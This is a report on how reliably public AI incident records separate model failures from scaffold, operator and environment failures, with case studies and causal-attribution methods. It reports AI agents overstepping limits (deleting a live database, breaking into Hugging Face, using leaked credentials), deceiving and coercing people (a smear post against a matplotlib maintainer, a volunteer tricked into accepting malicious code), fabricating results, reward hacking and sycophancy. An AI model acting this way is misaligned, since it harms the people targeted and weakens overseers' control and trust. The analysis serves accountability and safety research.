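# How reliably public AI incident records tell model failures from scaffolding failures

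## What AI incident records are and which parts of a system they can blame

An AI incident record is a public account of a harm or near-harm in which an AI system played some part. It can be a database entry, a press story, or a report that an AI company publishes about its own product. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists several uses for such information: stopping past harms from recurring, noticing new risks, checking whether safety measures work, and estimating risks for insurers. Most of these uses depend on knowing why a harm happened.

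The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a database called the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An entry dated 9 November 2026 concerns William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who gave Anthropic's AI model Claude a routine editing job. Claude deleted his syllabus and a year's worth of his lecture notes, though the files later proved recoverable. The entry contains almost no other information, and these facts are consistent with at least five explanations of where the fault lay.

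| Where the fault may lie | What the term covers | How the deletion might have come about |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network and the dispositions its training gave it | Claude misread the request, or was too ready to take a drastic step to finish it |
| Scaffold | The software and text around the model: system prompt, tools, memory, permissions, filters (some sources call it a harness) | The software gave the model a delete command and asked nobody to confirm its use |
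| Environment | The systems, networks and data that an AI agent can reach while it works | The notes lay in the folder where the agent was working, with no backup beside them |
| Operator | The person or organisation that deploys and configures the system | Whoever set up the tool opened a whole folder to it when one file would have done |
| User | The person who gives the system its requests, who may also try to manipulate it | The request was loose enough that clearing out files looked like part of the editing |

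Everything in the right-hand column is conjecture. A reader can't tell from the entry which of the five possibilities is right, and several could be true at once. The entry's explanation, which a language model wrote from news coverage, is that Claude "malfunctioned" by deleting files instead of doing the task, which sounds like blaming the model. A few sentences later, the entry mentions the "risks of granting AI systems broad file access" and the importance of backups, which concern the permissions and the folder.

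The right fix depends on which part failed. If Claude had learned to treat deletion lightly, Anthropic would need to change its training, and other products built on the same model might share the fault. If the software merely lacked a confirmation step, a programmer could add one and leave the model alone. A record may clearly show that harm occurred but give poor evidence of why. This report examines how often that happens, and for which kinds of record.

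### Where the borders blur

Baude may belong in two rows of the table, since a person who sets up an agent on his own computer and then gives it work is both its operator and its user.

The system prompt is harder to classify, because it is part of the scaffold but works by changing what the model does. A developer puts this text in front of every conversation. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The new text triggered the behaviour, but how widely a model applies such an instruction also depends on its training. Developers also use the system prompt to correct a model's behaviour.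 In September 2024 Anthropic added a line to Claude's system prompt telling it not to describe news from after its training data ended as unverified. Ezell and colleagues suspect that Claude had been confusing users on this point. If so, Anthropic used the scaffold to address a shortcoming in the model.

Model and scaffold are even harder to separate in products that companies keep retraining. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI hypothesized that several changes had combined badly, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Feedback and fresh data reach a model through training, while memory, as a store of earlier conversations, is normally part of the scaffold. Users saw a single change in the chatbot's behavior, whichever parts caused it.

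Blame is also hard to assign when a user manipulates the system. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI harms, has an entry from May 2026 in which a user of the social network X reportedly induced a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists it among the database's new incidents. The user set out to trick the bot, but somebody had also built the bot so that a message could make it transfer money. McGregor (2026), who directs the organisation behind the database, says in the talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that getting a hosted model to serve a request it was never meant to serve is a security incident as well as misuse.

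Even the meaning of "scaffold" varies. Ezell and colleagues use it only for the code that passes inputs and outputs between the model, the user and the tools. They count the system prompt separately and put tools under context, along with the task and the information an agent reads. They acknowledge that some factors fit two categories. The reward function used in training, for example, is part of the system but also encodes the goal of a task. They advise putting a factor in whichever category best helps to find a fix. This works better for an engineer repairing a system than for a statistician, because two analysts with different repairs in mind can classify the same event differently without either being wrong.

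### How the databases collect their entries

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which grew out of a spreadsheet in 2018, distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a document published elsewhere, usually a news article, though it can also be a court filing or social-media post. An incident is an entry in which the AIID's editors summarize one event and attach the reports about it. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. One of the two attached reports says that one worker was in critical condition and 54 other workers needed treatment. The other says that 24 were in hospital, and the editors' summary uses that figure.

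Anyone may submit a report to the AIID, and human editors decide which incident it belongs to. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named contributors had sent in more than four fifths of all submissions, and that most of these contributors had come across an article and passed it on. The editors' own interests also affect what gets recorded. After noticing reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched back through the local press, which led to a cluster of Kosovan incidents being added to the database. By May 2026 the AIID held 6,173 reports, and by the end of July its incident numbers had reached 1618.

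The OECD's monitor is far larger because it is automated. In mid-November 2026 the OECD counted about 19,051 incidents and hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model removes the groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither, and the individual articles are then labelled in the same way. If most of the articles in a group have a different label from the group's, their label overrides it. Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as the type and severity of harm, using three articles from highly ranked outlets. The OECD does not independently verify the articles' content.

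Timing limits what such a system can record about causes. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. The program also writes its summary when the event first enters the database, so the findings of an investigation that takes three weeks will not reach the original entry. Mengesha and colleagues point out that articles about an incident often appear months or even years afterwards. If somebody submits a late report to AIID, editors can attach it to the original incident and revise the description.

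Three smaller efforts supplement these two. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) relies on people to select and describe cases from public sources. Its scope is wider than the AIID's, since a controversy need not involve a bounded harmful event. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT collects no reports of its own and instead runs a language model over the AIID's, assigning each incident a type of risk and scores for the severity of harm. More recent versions also list possible causes, which the model infers from those same reports. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, which describes the method, reports that the program stores a short justification for every decision so that a person can trace errors, but that it still misclassifies some incidents.

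The newest collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), covers only agents, which are AI systems that act through tools rather than just answering. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the older databases, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records as of September 2026. Each record needs a working source and a supporting word-for-word quotation. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked them all. The registry separates real harm from demonstrations. For example, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes, and this is labelled as realised harm. A demonstrated data leak from Microsoft's Copilot is labelled only as a capability, because nobody documented a harmed customer.

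The registry also comes closest to recording the parts in the table above. Its creators work for a company that sells security products for agents. They hold that "agent failures are system failures", in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority, and they made fields for such details compulsory. Even so, the tool access field is marked "unknown" in all 487 records.

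Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of conditions an event must meet before any of these collections can include it. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach a person willing to report it, and a database must pick it up and find it within scope. Recognition comes early, so by the time an editor or a program first sees the story, somebody has usually already blamed "the AI", and that person is often a victim or a reporter who cannot examine the software.

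### What counts as an incident

As of July 2025, Wei and Heim found no consensus on what an AI incident is. Their working definition covers events that caused harm and near misses that could have caused it.

The AIID's rules are now in their second version, which Atherton and McGregor set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). An incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The system must have played an important role in the chain of events, but it need not be the only or main cause. Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They write "reportedly" or "allegedly" where a fact rests on a claim. Atherton and McGregor also caution researchers that an incident's title is "not a finding of legal liability or technical causation".

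The guide defines "system" just as broadly, to include interfaces, tools, data, human operators and workflows as well as the model, so an event can qualify whichever of the five sources was at fault. An entry's main fields name the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, whoever was harmed, and the implicated systems. Both a model and the product built on it are listed in that last field. Optional sets of labels describe causes in more detail.

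The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Because the definition covers both use and malfunction, a fraudster's misuse of a chatbot and a chatbot's own error both count as incidents. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

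The OECD monitor's plausibility test for hazards is easy to pass. In November 2026 the monitor's listed hazards included a forecast of job losses in Germany and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The AIID has a category of "issues" for harms that have yet to occur or come to light, but its incident collection normally leaves out forecasts. The two also differ in how much the AI must have done. The OECD's monitor classed a leak of Korean companies' account data from Anthropic's Claude service as an AI incident because Claude was the service affected, and the explanation doesn't mention anything the model did. The AIID's guide gives an example of a case outside the database's scope, in which a company's AI programme exposes employee data through faulty access controls and no AI component causes the exposure.

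The AIID counts an event as a near-harm if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. The rule is reasonable, but it means the archive normally has no record of built-in safeguards working, while it accumulates cases in which safeguards failed or did not exist.

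### What companies report about themselves

Outsiders write most of these records, and they rarely see the evidence needed to determine what caused an incident. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator would want logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of its tools. The logs might include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The developer and the operator often have this material, but public databases usually lack it because contribution is voluntary and the contents can be sensitive.

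AI companies now publish their own incident reports, such as OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o and xAI's statement about Grok. These reports are valuable because they can include facts that only an insider could know, such as a change to the system prompt. But Atherton and McGregor warn their editors that an institution can be authoritative about what it did and still protect itself when it explains who was responsible. McGregor notes that a catalogue of accidents helps a company make better products but can also be used in a product-liability case, which gives the company a reason to say less.

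The law does little to make these files public. The EU's AI Act requires that serious incidents be reported to authorities, but not that the reports be published, and Mengesha and colleagues found the same gap in the narrower laws of California and, from 2027, New York. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department's website, Australia's prime minister announced a regulator that will require rapid incident reports. For now, companies decide how much of their internal information about an incident to disclose. Even a company willing to disclose everything may not know the full explanation. OpenAI had full access to its own training runs, but wrote only that its changes to GPT-4o "may have played a part".

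## Who acted, what caused the harm, and who is responsible

OpenAI knew which model had flattered its users, but it could not say for certain why. An incident record can likewise support an actor attribution, which is a finding about who or what performed an act, without providing a causal explanation of why the act happened. Responsibility is a separate question about who had a duty to prevent the harm and who should answer for it now.

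Who acted, what caused the harm and who is responsible can be very different questions, as an invented case shows. A dental clinic uses an AI agent to chase unpaid bills. A patient's employer receives an email from the agent that gives the patient's name, the sum she owes and the treatment she had. This could have happened in at least three ways.

| What happened | Who acted | Why | Who may be responsible |
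|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's manager told the agent to write to the employer | The agent, on the manager's order | The manager wanted to shame the patient into paying | The manager and the clinic |
| The agent asked the clinic's address book for the patient's email address and got her employer's | The agent | A tool was faulty | The clinic, and perhaps the firm that supplied the address book |
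| The patient ignored two reminders, so the agent looked up her employer and wrote there, though nobody had suggested it | The agent | The model was too ready to apply pressure, and the software let it write to anyone | The clinic, and perhaps the company that trained the model |

The patient sees the same email each time, and so does any reporter she tells. Only someone with the clinic's logs could tell the three histories apart, and even they might not learn why a model applied pressure that nobody had asked for. The clinic appears in every row of the last column, but for different reasons: it ordered the act, relied on a tool it had not checked, or let an agent contact strangers without review. Knowing the cause helps establish what each party did wrong, but it doesn't identify a single guilty party.

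Real cases can involve several parties. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes experiments in which outsiders got AI agents to act against their owners' interests. For one case, the paper leaves open whether the fault lies with the outsider who made the request, the agent that carried it out, or the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to its computer.

Even identifying who acted takes several steps. A company under attack can see an agent's actions and network traffic, but these do not identify the model's vendor or the account running the agent, as *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody could identify the source until the two companies connected their separate investigations.

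The clinic's first history also shows a weakness in the distinction between who acted and why. If the manager ordered the email, one could say that the agent acted, or that the manager acted through the agent. Whether a human gave the order bears on both questions.

### Ratings for 18 agent incidents

In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) apply theories from criminology to AI agents. They graded incidents separately on who acted and what caused the harm. The actor attribution grade is their confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions. The causal explanation grade is their confidence in the stated reason, and it can be high only if there was a controlled comparison or independent corroboration.

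The sample contains 18 incidents, grouped into 16 table rows. Each was publicly documented between February and September 2026 and has an accessible primary source, such as a developer's disclosure, a government report, an independent investigation, a controlled study or a victim's own account. The sample excludes incidents known only through the press and cases in which a human directed the misuse.

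Lemieux and Abouzeid rate 13 of the 16 rows high on who acted, but only one high on why, with seven medium and eight low. One of the low rows concerns an internal OpenAI model asked to find earnings data for a county. After ordinary retrieval failed, it used a leaked credential it had found online, still got no data, and then supplied nine values that it claimed to have copied from a chart. OpenAI could establish that its model did all this, but Lemieux and Abouzeid think at least two explanations fit the evidence. The model may have learned to exploit the way its graders scored answers, or it may have turned to illegitimate means because the legitimate route was blocked. The one row rated high on why covers economics experiments in which pricing agents arrived at prices above the competitive level without agreeing to. Researchers designed those experiments to find causes.

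The gap between the two columns comes partly from the grading rules. A developer's logs are enough for a high grade on who acted, but a high grade on why requires an experiment or an outside check. The stricter rule is sensible because developers do change their minds about causes. In July 2026 Anthropic published an explanation of three incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. It revised that explanation within six weeks but never changed its account of which models had acted.

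The figure of 13 in 16 probably makes the public record as a whole look better than it is. Lemieux and Abouzeid left out press-only stories and human-directed misuse, which include many of the cases where it is hard to tell who acted. Most of the remaining rows concern models that a developer was training or testing, so the developer already knew whose agent it was. The AI Incident Database consists largely of press reports, so a sample from it would very likely score lower on both questions.

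Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge most of the other limits. In each of their cases, an agent departed from a rule and somebody chose to disclose it. They have no comparison cases in which agents behaved well, and for all but one source they don't know how many runs went without trouble, so their table can't show how common these departures are. They coded the incidents independently and then settled their disagreements, but they don't report how often they had agreed.

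### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Only one row is low on both questions. It is also the only one that comes from an agent in ordinary public use.

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed a proposed code change from the account MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human who understands the code to vouch for each contribution, and MJ Rathbun was apparently an AI agent. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. A blog post of about 1,100 words then appeared under the agent's name. It accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, and mixed material about his past work with invented details. The agent later posted an apology.

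Shambaugh, the victim, gave the first public account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He wrote that "more than likely there was no human telling the AI to do this" and called the event a case of misaligned AI behaviour in the wild. He did not yet know the agent's model or instructions, and asked its owner what they were. Willison (2026) shared the story on 12 February. He identified the software partly from the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile, and judged the agent autonomous because it had answered the rejection with a link to its own blog.

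Some press coverage left out the uncertainty about who acted and why. The Tom's Hardware headline *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* stated as fact that the AI acted, and the word "rogue" hinted at why. Gizmodo's *It’s Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* criticized such stories as too credulous. Ars Technica withdrew its article because its reporter had used an AI tool that made up quotations from Shambaugh. Shambaugh complained that some readers then took the retraction to mean that the attack itself was in doubt.

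Shambaugh also looked for better evidence in the account's public activity data on GitHub, the site where the code is kept. The data showed the account working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept that up by hand, so the pattern is good evidence that software was running the account. It is much weaker evidence that no human was involved, because an operator could have prompted the attack with one short instruction. Shambaugh wrote that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the attack.

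The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told it to set its own reminders, check for replies to its work and blog often. The operator's messages were usually five to ten words long, such as "respond how you want" or "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and claimed to have told the agent afterwards only to act more professionally.

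The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the part of an OpenClaw agent's scaffold that sets its personality. The file includes the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", along with instructions to push back against anyone who tries to intimidate the agent and to champion free speech. It also includes the rule "Don't be an asshole". It contains nothing about attacking people and none of the elaborate trickery people use to get past a model's safeguards.

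This disclosure made it much more plausible that the cause lay in the scaffold, but it didn't settle who had written it. OpenClaw's standard version of the file already encourages an agent to have opinions and invites it to edit the file as it goes along. The operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and free speech had been added. The misspelt lines look human-written to Shambaugh, and many of the others look machine-written. If the agent wrote some of them, a model helped produce the instructions that later shaped its behaviour.

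Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. These estimates imply a 95% chance that an agent published the attack, but only a 75% chance that it did so on its own. That difference explains much of the gap between Shambaugh's confidence and the low grade from Lemieux and Abouzeid, who asked whether an *autonomous* agent had acted. The public evidence on that point is mostly the account of an anonymous operator with an obvious reason to play down their own part.

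The operator rotated between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did, and nobody has established which model wrote the post. Researchers therefore can't run the most useful test, which is to give the same model the same SOUL.md and the same rejection many times, then repeat this with a milder file. There is also no public log of what the operator typed during the 59 hours. The published SOUL.md may not be authentic or complete. A later post by the agent contains a matching text without the last several lines, but the operator could have written that post too.

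Later accounts use this evidence very differently. According to a subheading in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the personality file "drove" the agent's aggression. That is plausible, but no one has tested it. The article is more careful about the operator's role, reporting only as a claim that the operator neither initiated the post nor read it beforehand.

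*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) presents the case as a real-world warning sign before describing its own simulations. It says an autonomous agent attacked the maintainer "to coerce him into reversing the decision". The paper states this motive as a fact and leaves out the operator's file and messages, which had been public for five months. It also defines agentic misalignment as a model's pursuit of its own motivation against a user's instructions. The instruction this agent most clearly broke was the rule against being an asshole. But if the operator's account is true, the agent had also been told not to stand down and to respond however it wanted, so it is debatable whether the attack went against its instructions.

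*No One to Blame* (August 2026) is closer to the evidence on cause, stating that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack. It is less precise about dates. It describes the operator as unidentifiable for over a week, but Shambaugh counted six days until the operator came forward. In another sense, the operator is still unidentified. Lemieux and Abouzeid know about the disclosure, but both posts they cite for the case are dated 12 February, before it happened.

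The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* includes the disclosure as the last of its six reports. The entry's description still says only that the operator and the model were not identified, which is true but omits that the instructions are now public. The entry lists SOUL.md as an implicated system, alongside matplotlib and GitHub. It also lists both an unknown person and the agent itself, MJ Rathbun, as deployers, so any count of deployers across the database would include the agent as its own deployer.

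People who want to prevent another smear campaign like this one need to know whether someone ordered it or the agent started it unasked. The first danger calls for ways to trace and deter operators, and the second for changes to models or a human check before an agent publishes anything. Shambaugh doubts that the exact history matters very much, because it's bad for the next target whether people can easily order such campaigns or agents can start them unasked. He has a point where victims are concerned.

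### "Rogue" agents and corporate decisions

Lemieux and Abouzeid assign responsibility even though the actor and the cause are uncertain. For cases in which an agent coerces an outsider, including this one, they place the main duty of prevention on the operator, who controls the agent's instructions, permissions and supervision. They allocate duties according to who can prevent the harm, and they treat blame and legal liability as separate matters. They assign no duty to the AI system because it controls none of the conditions it works under.

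Calling an agent "rogue" tends to hide the people who control those conditions. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make this argument about the Hugging Face intrusion in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. In their view, a model has no intent or knowledge of its own, and its behaviour follows from people's decisions about its goals and safeguards. They list several such decisions at OpenAI, including one, three days before the breach, to resume the evaluations after partial repairs. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", by which they mean conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards. An investigator who starts by asking why the model misbehaved, they warn, may end up helping the company defend itself, because the event will then look novel and impossible to foresee.

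*Operational Agency* (2026) explains how an AI's autonomy can shield the user, the deployer and the developer from liability at once. Several legal doctrines depend on what a person intended or could foresee, or whether they could supervise the act. Someone who gives an agent only a general instruction, such as "Respond how you want", may escape liability under all of them.

Lemieux and Abouzeid point out a related drawback of "misaligned". It is the developers' own word, and it keeps attention on the model and its maker, so other parties whose controls failed are overlooked. Lemieux and Abouzeid instead use "deviant", which means that a system departed from a rule, whatever the reason.

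One can accept all this and still treat the model as a possible cause. Nguyen and colleagues write that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". The same is true of a car's brakes in that sense. When a car crashes, engineers still have to find out whether the brakes or the tyres failed, and a brake failure does not excuse the carmaker. A model's dispositions come from training that a company chose to carry out, and the company also chose to release the model. If the model failed, there are more corporate decisions to examine: how the developer trained it, what tests the developer ran, and what the developer knew when it put the model on sale.

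*Acting with AI* (2026) reaches much the same result for a case modelled closely on the matplotlib attack. In its legal analysis, responsibility depends on whether a person or institution designed, deployed or ran a system that could publish false factual claims about people without meaningful review, not on the AI's intent. An operator's liability depends on how far they knowingly let the agent act alone and whether they disregarded signs of trouble. The developer or deployer may still be primarily liable if the product let an agent publish such material with no specific permission and no prior check.

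Evidence about models can even strengthen the case against a company. Lynch and colleagues had reported a year earlier that models from across the industry would blackmail people in some simulated settings. A developer that has read such results can't easily claim that nobody foresaw an agent trying to coerce someone. Leaving the model out of an inquiry also makes it harder to choose the right safeguards. Lynch and colleagues note that a model that fails to recognise a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and goes ahead.

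Nguyen and colleagues argue more convincingly that investigators should examine the company's decisions before the model's behaviour. Company decisions leave dated records that a regulator can demand, while explaining a model's behaviour may take months and usually depends on the company's help. The cause can still affect how much blame each party deserves. A clinic whose billing agent found a way to write to an employer would have a better defence if it had tested the agent and restricted whom it could contact. The operator of MJ Rathbun has no such defence. They say they did not review the attack before the agent posted it, and they kept the agent running for six days afterwards.

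## When the model rather than the scaffold is the cause

Nobody could rerun MJ Rathbun with a milder personality file, so nobody knows whether the file caused the attack on Shambaugh. The scaffold is a cause of a harm if changing it, with the same model, task and environment, makes the harm less frequent. The model is a cause if using a different model in the same scaffold makes the harm less frequent. Investigators need many runs to establish either, because a model can act differently each time on identical input. They also need to name the replacement. The attack wouldn't have happened without any model, but that is true of every AI incident and doesn't show how to prevent another.

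Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, turned this idea into a procedure for testing incident reports. They treat a report as a claim that some hazard makes an agent more likely to cause harm, and they write the size of the effect as:

Pr(harm | do(hazard)) − Pr(harm | do(no hazard))

The "do" means that the experimenters add or remove the hazard themselves. For the Replit deletion, they built an offline copy of a coding project whose tests ran against the live database, plus a matched copy whose tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of their sessions with the live database and left them intact in all 15 sessions with the temporary one. Across 108 such reconstructions, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

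A result like this shows that a shared database can make agents destroy data, but it can't show what happened inside Replit, because Wang and colleagues did not have Replit's logs. Although the hazards they studied are mostly in the environment, the same subtraction works for a model or a scaffold if the experimenter changes only one of them.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's office agent sometimes deletes files it should keep. Testers give it the same 100 tasks with two models, A and B, and two scaffolds. Scaffold X lets the agent delete files immediately, while scaffold Y asks a person to confirm first.

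| Share of tasks that end in harm | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 2% |
| Model B | 10% | 1% |

The company has been running model A in scaffold X. Changing only the scaffold would cut the harm from 40% to 2%, a drop of 38 percentage points. Changing only the model would cut it to 10%, a drop of 30 points. The two drops add up to 68 points, more than the original 40, but making both changes would remove only 39.

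The total is too high because it counts some tasks twice. In the simplest pattern that fits the table, 40 tasks go wrong with model A in scaffold X. Either change alone would prevent 29 of these failures. Another nine would be prevented only by the new scaffold, one only by the new model, and one would happen even with both. In the 29, model A's tendency to delete and scaffold X's failure to ask are both but-for causes, meaning that the harm would not have happened if either had been absent. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and scaffolds on medical tasks, makes the general point that if a scaffold suits some models better than others, that interaction increases the average effects of both changing scaffolds and changing models.

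To get shares that add up to 39, we have to divide the 29 points between the scaffold and the model. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation, does this by averaging each factor's credit over the two possible orders of the changes. If the company changes the scaffold first, the scaffold gets credit for 38 points and the model for one. If it changes the model first, the model gets 30 and the scaffold nine. The scaffold's average is (38 + 9) / 2 = 23.5 points, and the model's is (30 + 1) / 2 = 15.5. With only two factors, this is the same as splitting the 29 equally.

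The Shapley shares add up to the total and don't depend on which change is listed first, but they aren't a guide to which change the company should make. If it can make only one, it should compare the 38 points removed by changing the scaffold with the 30 removed by changing the model, and then look at the costs. Splitting equally the 29 points that either change would remove is a convention, so it isn't evidence of who was more at fault. The shares also depend on the replacements. If the alternative to A were a model that goes wrong in 35% of tasks in X and 1% in Y, the scaffold's share would rise to 36 points and the model's would fall to three, although nothing about A or X had changed.

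These are rates, but an incident record usually concerns one event. If switching to scaffold Y or model B never spoils a task that would have gone well, then for any given loss under model A and scaffold X, there is a 95% chance (38 out of 40) that scaffold Y would have prevented it and a 75% chance (30 out of 40) that model B would have. Real replacements sometimes do spoil such tasks.

### Different models in the same scaffold

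The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came close to such a comparison by accident. In late July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, whose agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in its 35.

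The gap is narrower when counted in runs instead of actions. Sol's two actions came from a single run and Mythos 5's came from nine, so 3% of Sol's runs were affected and 21% of Mythos 5's. If the runs had been independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 2% of the time, but they were not. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026), describing the same tests, reports that Sol used a GitHub credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public. The evidence for a real difference between the two models is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the totals of 17 actions and two would indicate.

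AISI also considered whether its own prompts caused the behaviour. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within bounds. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards out-of-bounds solutions, but it concluded that the faulty prompts did "not fully explain" the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had all the instructions they needed. A faulty prompt can't have directly caused the behaviour in those runs, though it may have contributed indirectly if the agents picked up something left behind by an agent with a faulty prompt.

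Willison puts more weight on the setup. He found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the disabled filters. His view is compatible with a difference between the models. Internet access can't explain why Mythos 5 did more than Sol, because all the runs had it. For the same reason, comparing the models can't show that access was a cause. But all 19 actions took place on the live internet, so cutting the connection would have prevented them.

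GPT-5.6 Sol behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise, but that result does not rank the two models in general. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Sol on software tasks in June. It detected cheating, a different kind of misconduct, at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same simple scaffold.

A model may also cause no harm because it isn't capable enough to. The five other models in AISI's exercise took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, but the counts alone don't show whether they held back or were unable to act. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless twin that requires similar work, and scores an agent's safety only on tasks whose twin it can complete. Agents of similar competence still differed markedly in how often they caused harm. Competence didn't guarantee safety either.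 Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's own scaffold, completed 92% of the twins and caused harm in 20.9% of the eligible risky tasks.

### Different scaffolds around the same model

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, with lighter scaffolding than customers get. OpenAI then measured how readily a model attacks systems outside the exercise in each kind of scaffold. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the result in two passages. In one, the propensity "can drop over 100x" with the production scaffold and system prompt of ChatGPT. In the other, it can fall below one per cent of the baseline with those of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary.

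Taken at face value, a hundredfold drop means that about 99 in every 100 of these attacks would not have happened without the light scaffold. But neither passage gives the underlying rates, the number of runs or the name of the model. A hundredfold drop could be a fall from 50% to 0.5%, which is 49.5 percentage points, or from 1% to 0.01%, which is less than one point. "Can drop" also leaves room for smaller effects in other conditions. OpenAI changed the software and the system prompt together, so the result doesn't separate the effect of better instructions from that of better controls.

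Even a very large scaffold effect doesn't rule out the model as a cause. In the invented example, the new scaffold removed nearly all the harm, but the new model alone would have removed three quarters of it. OpenAI's report also contains evidence that the model contributed. During training, one agent earned a reward by exploiting a flaw to copy a hidden program it was supposed to recreate. Such out-of-bounds probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The tasks mattered too. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board.

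Completing the comparison would require running a different model in the original light scaffold. Wang and colleagues did something similar for the first step of the incident, in which the agents began to coordinate. They ran 70 agents on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and made the task impossible for half of them. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests for help on it. When the same line listed a read-only copy, no agent posted. In a variant that also told the agents about scoring, 39 of 50 stuck agents sent messages despite an explicit rule against it. A flaw specific to OpenAI's training therefore probably doesn't fully explain the coordination. The experiment doesn't bear on the break-in, which the researchers could not rebuild offline.

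*ClawsBench* (2026), a set of simulated office tasks, goes further in identifying which part of a scaffold is responsible. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took unsafe actions in 33% of safety tests in Google's own scaffold, Gemini CLI, and in 18% in OpenClaw. Judging by the source code, this is probably because Gemini CLI's safety controls fail open, so an action can go ahead when a check doesn't work. Unsafe action rates in the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI supply for their own models were within three percentage points of those in OpenClaw, so the problem was a design choice in one product rather than a general weakness of company-built scaffolds.

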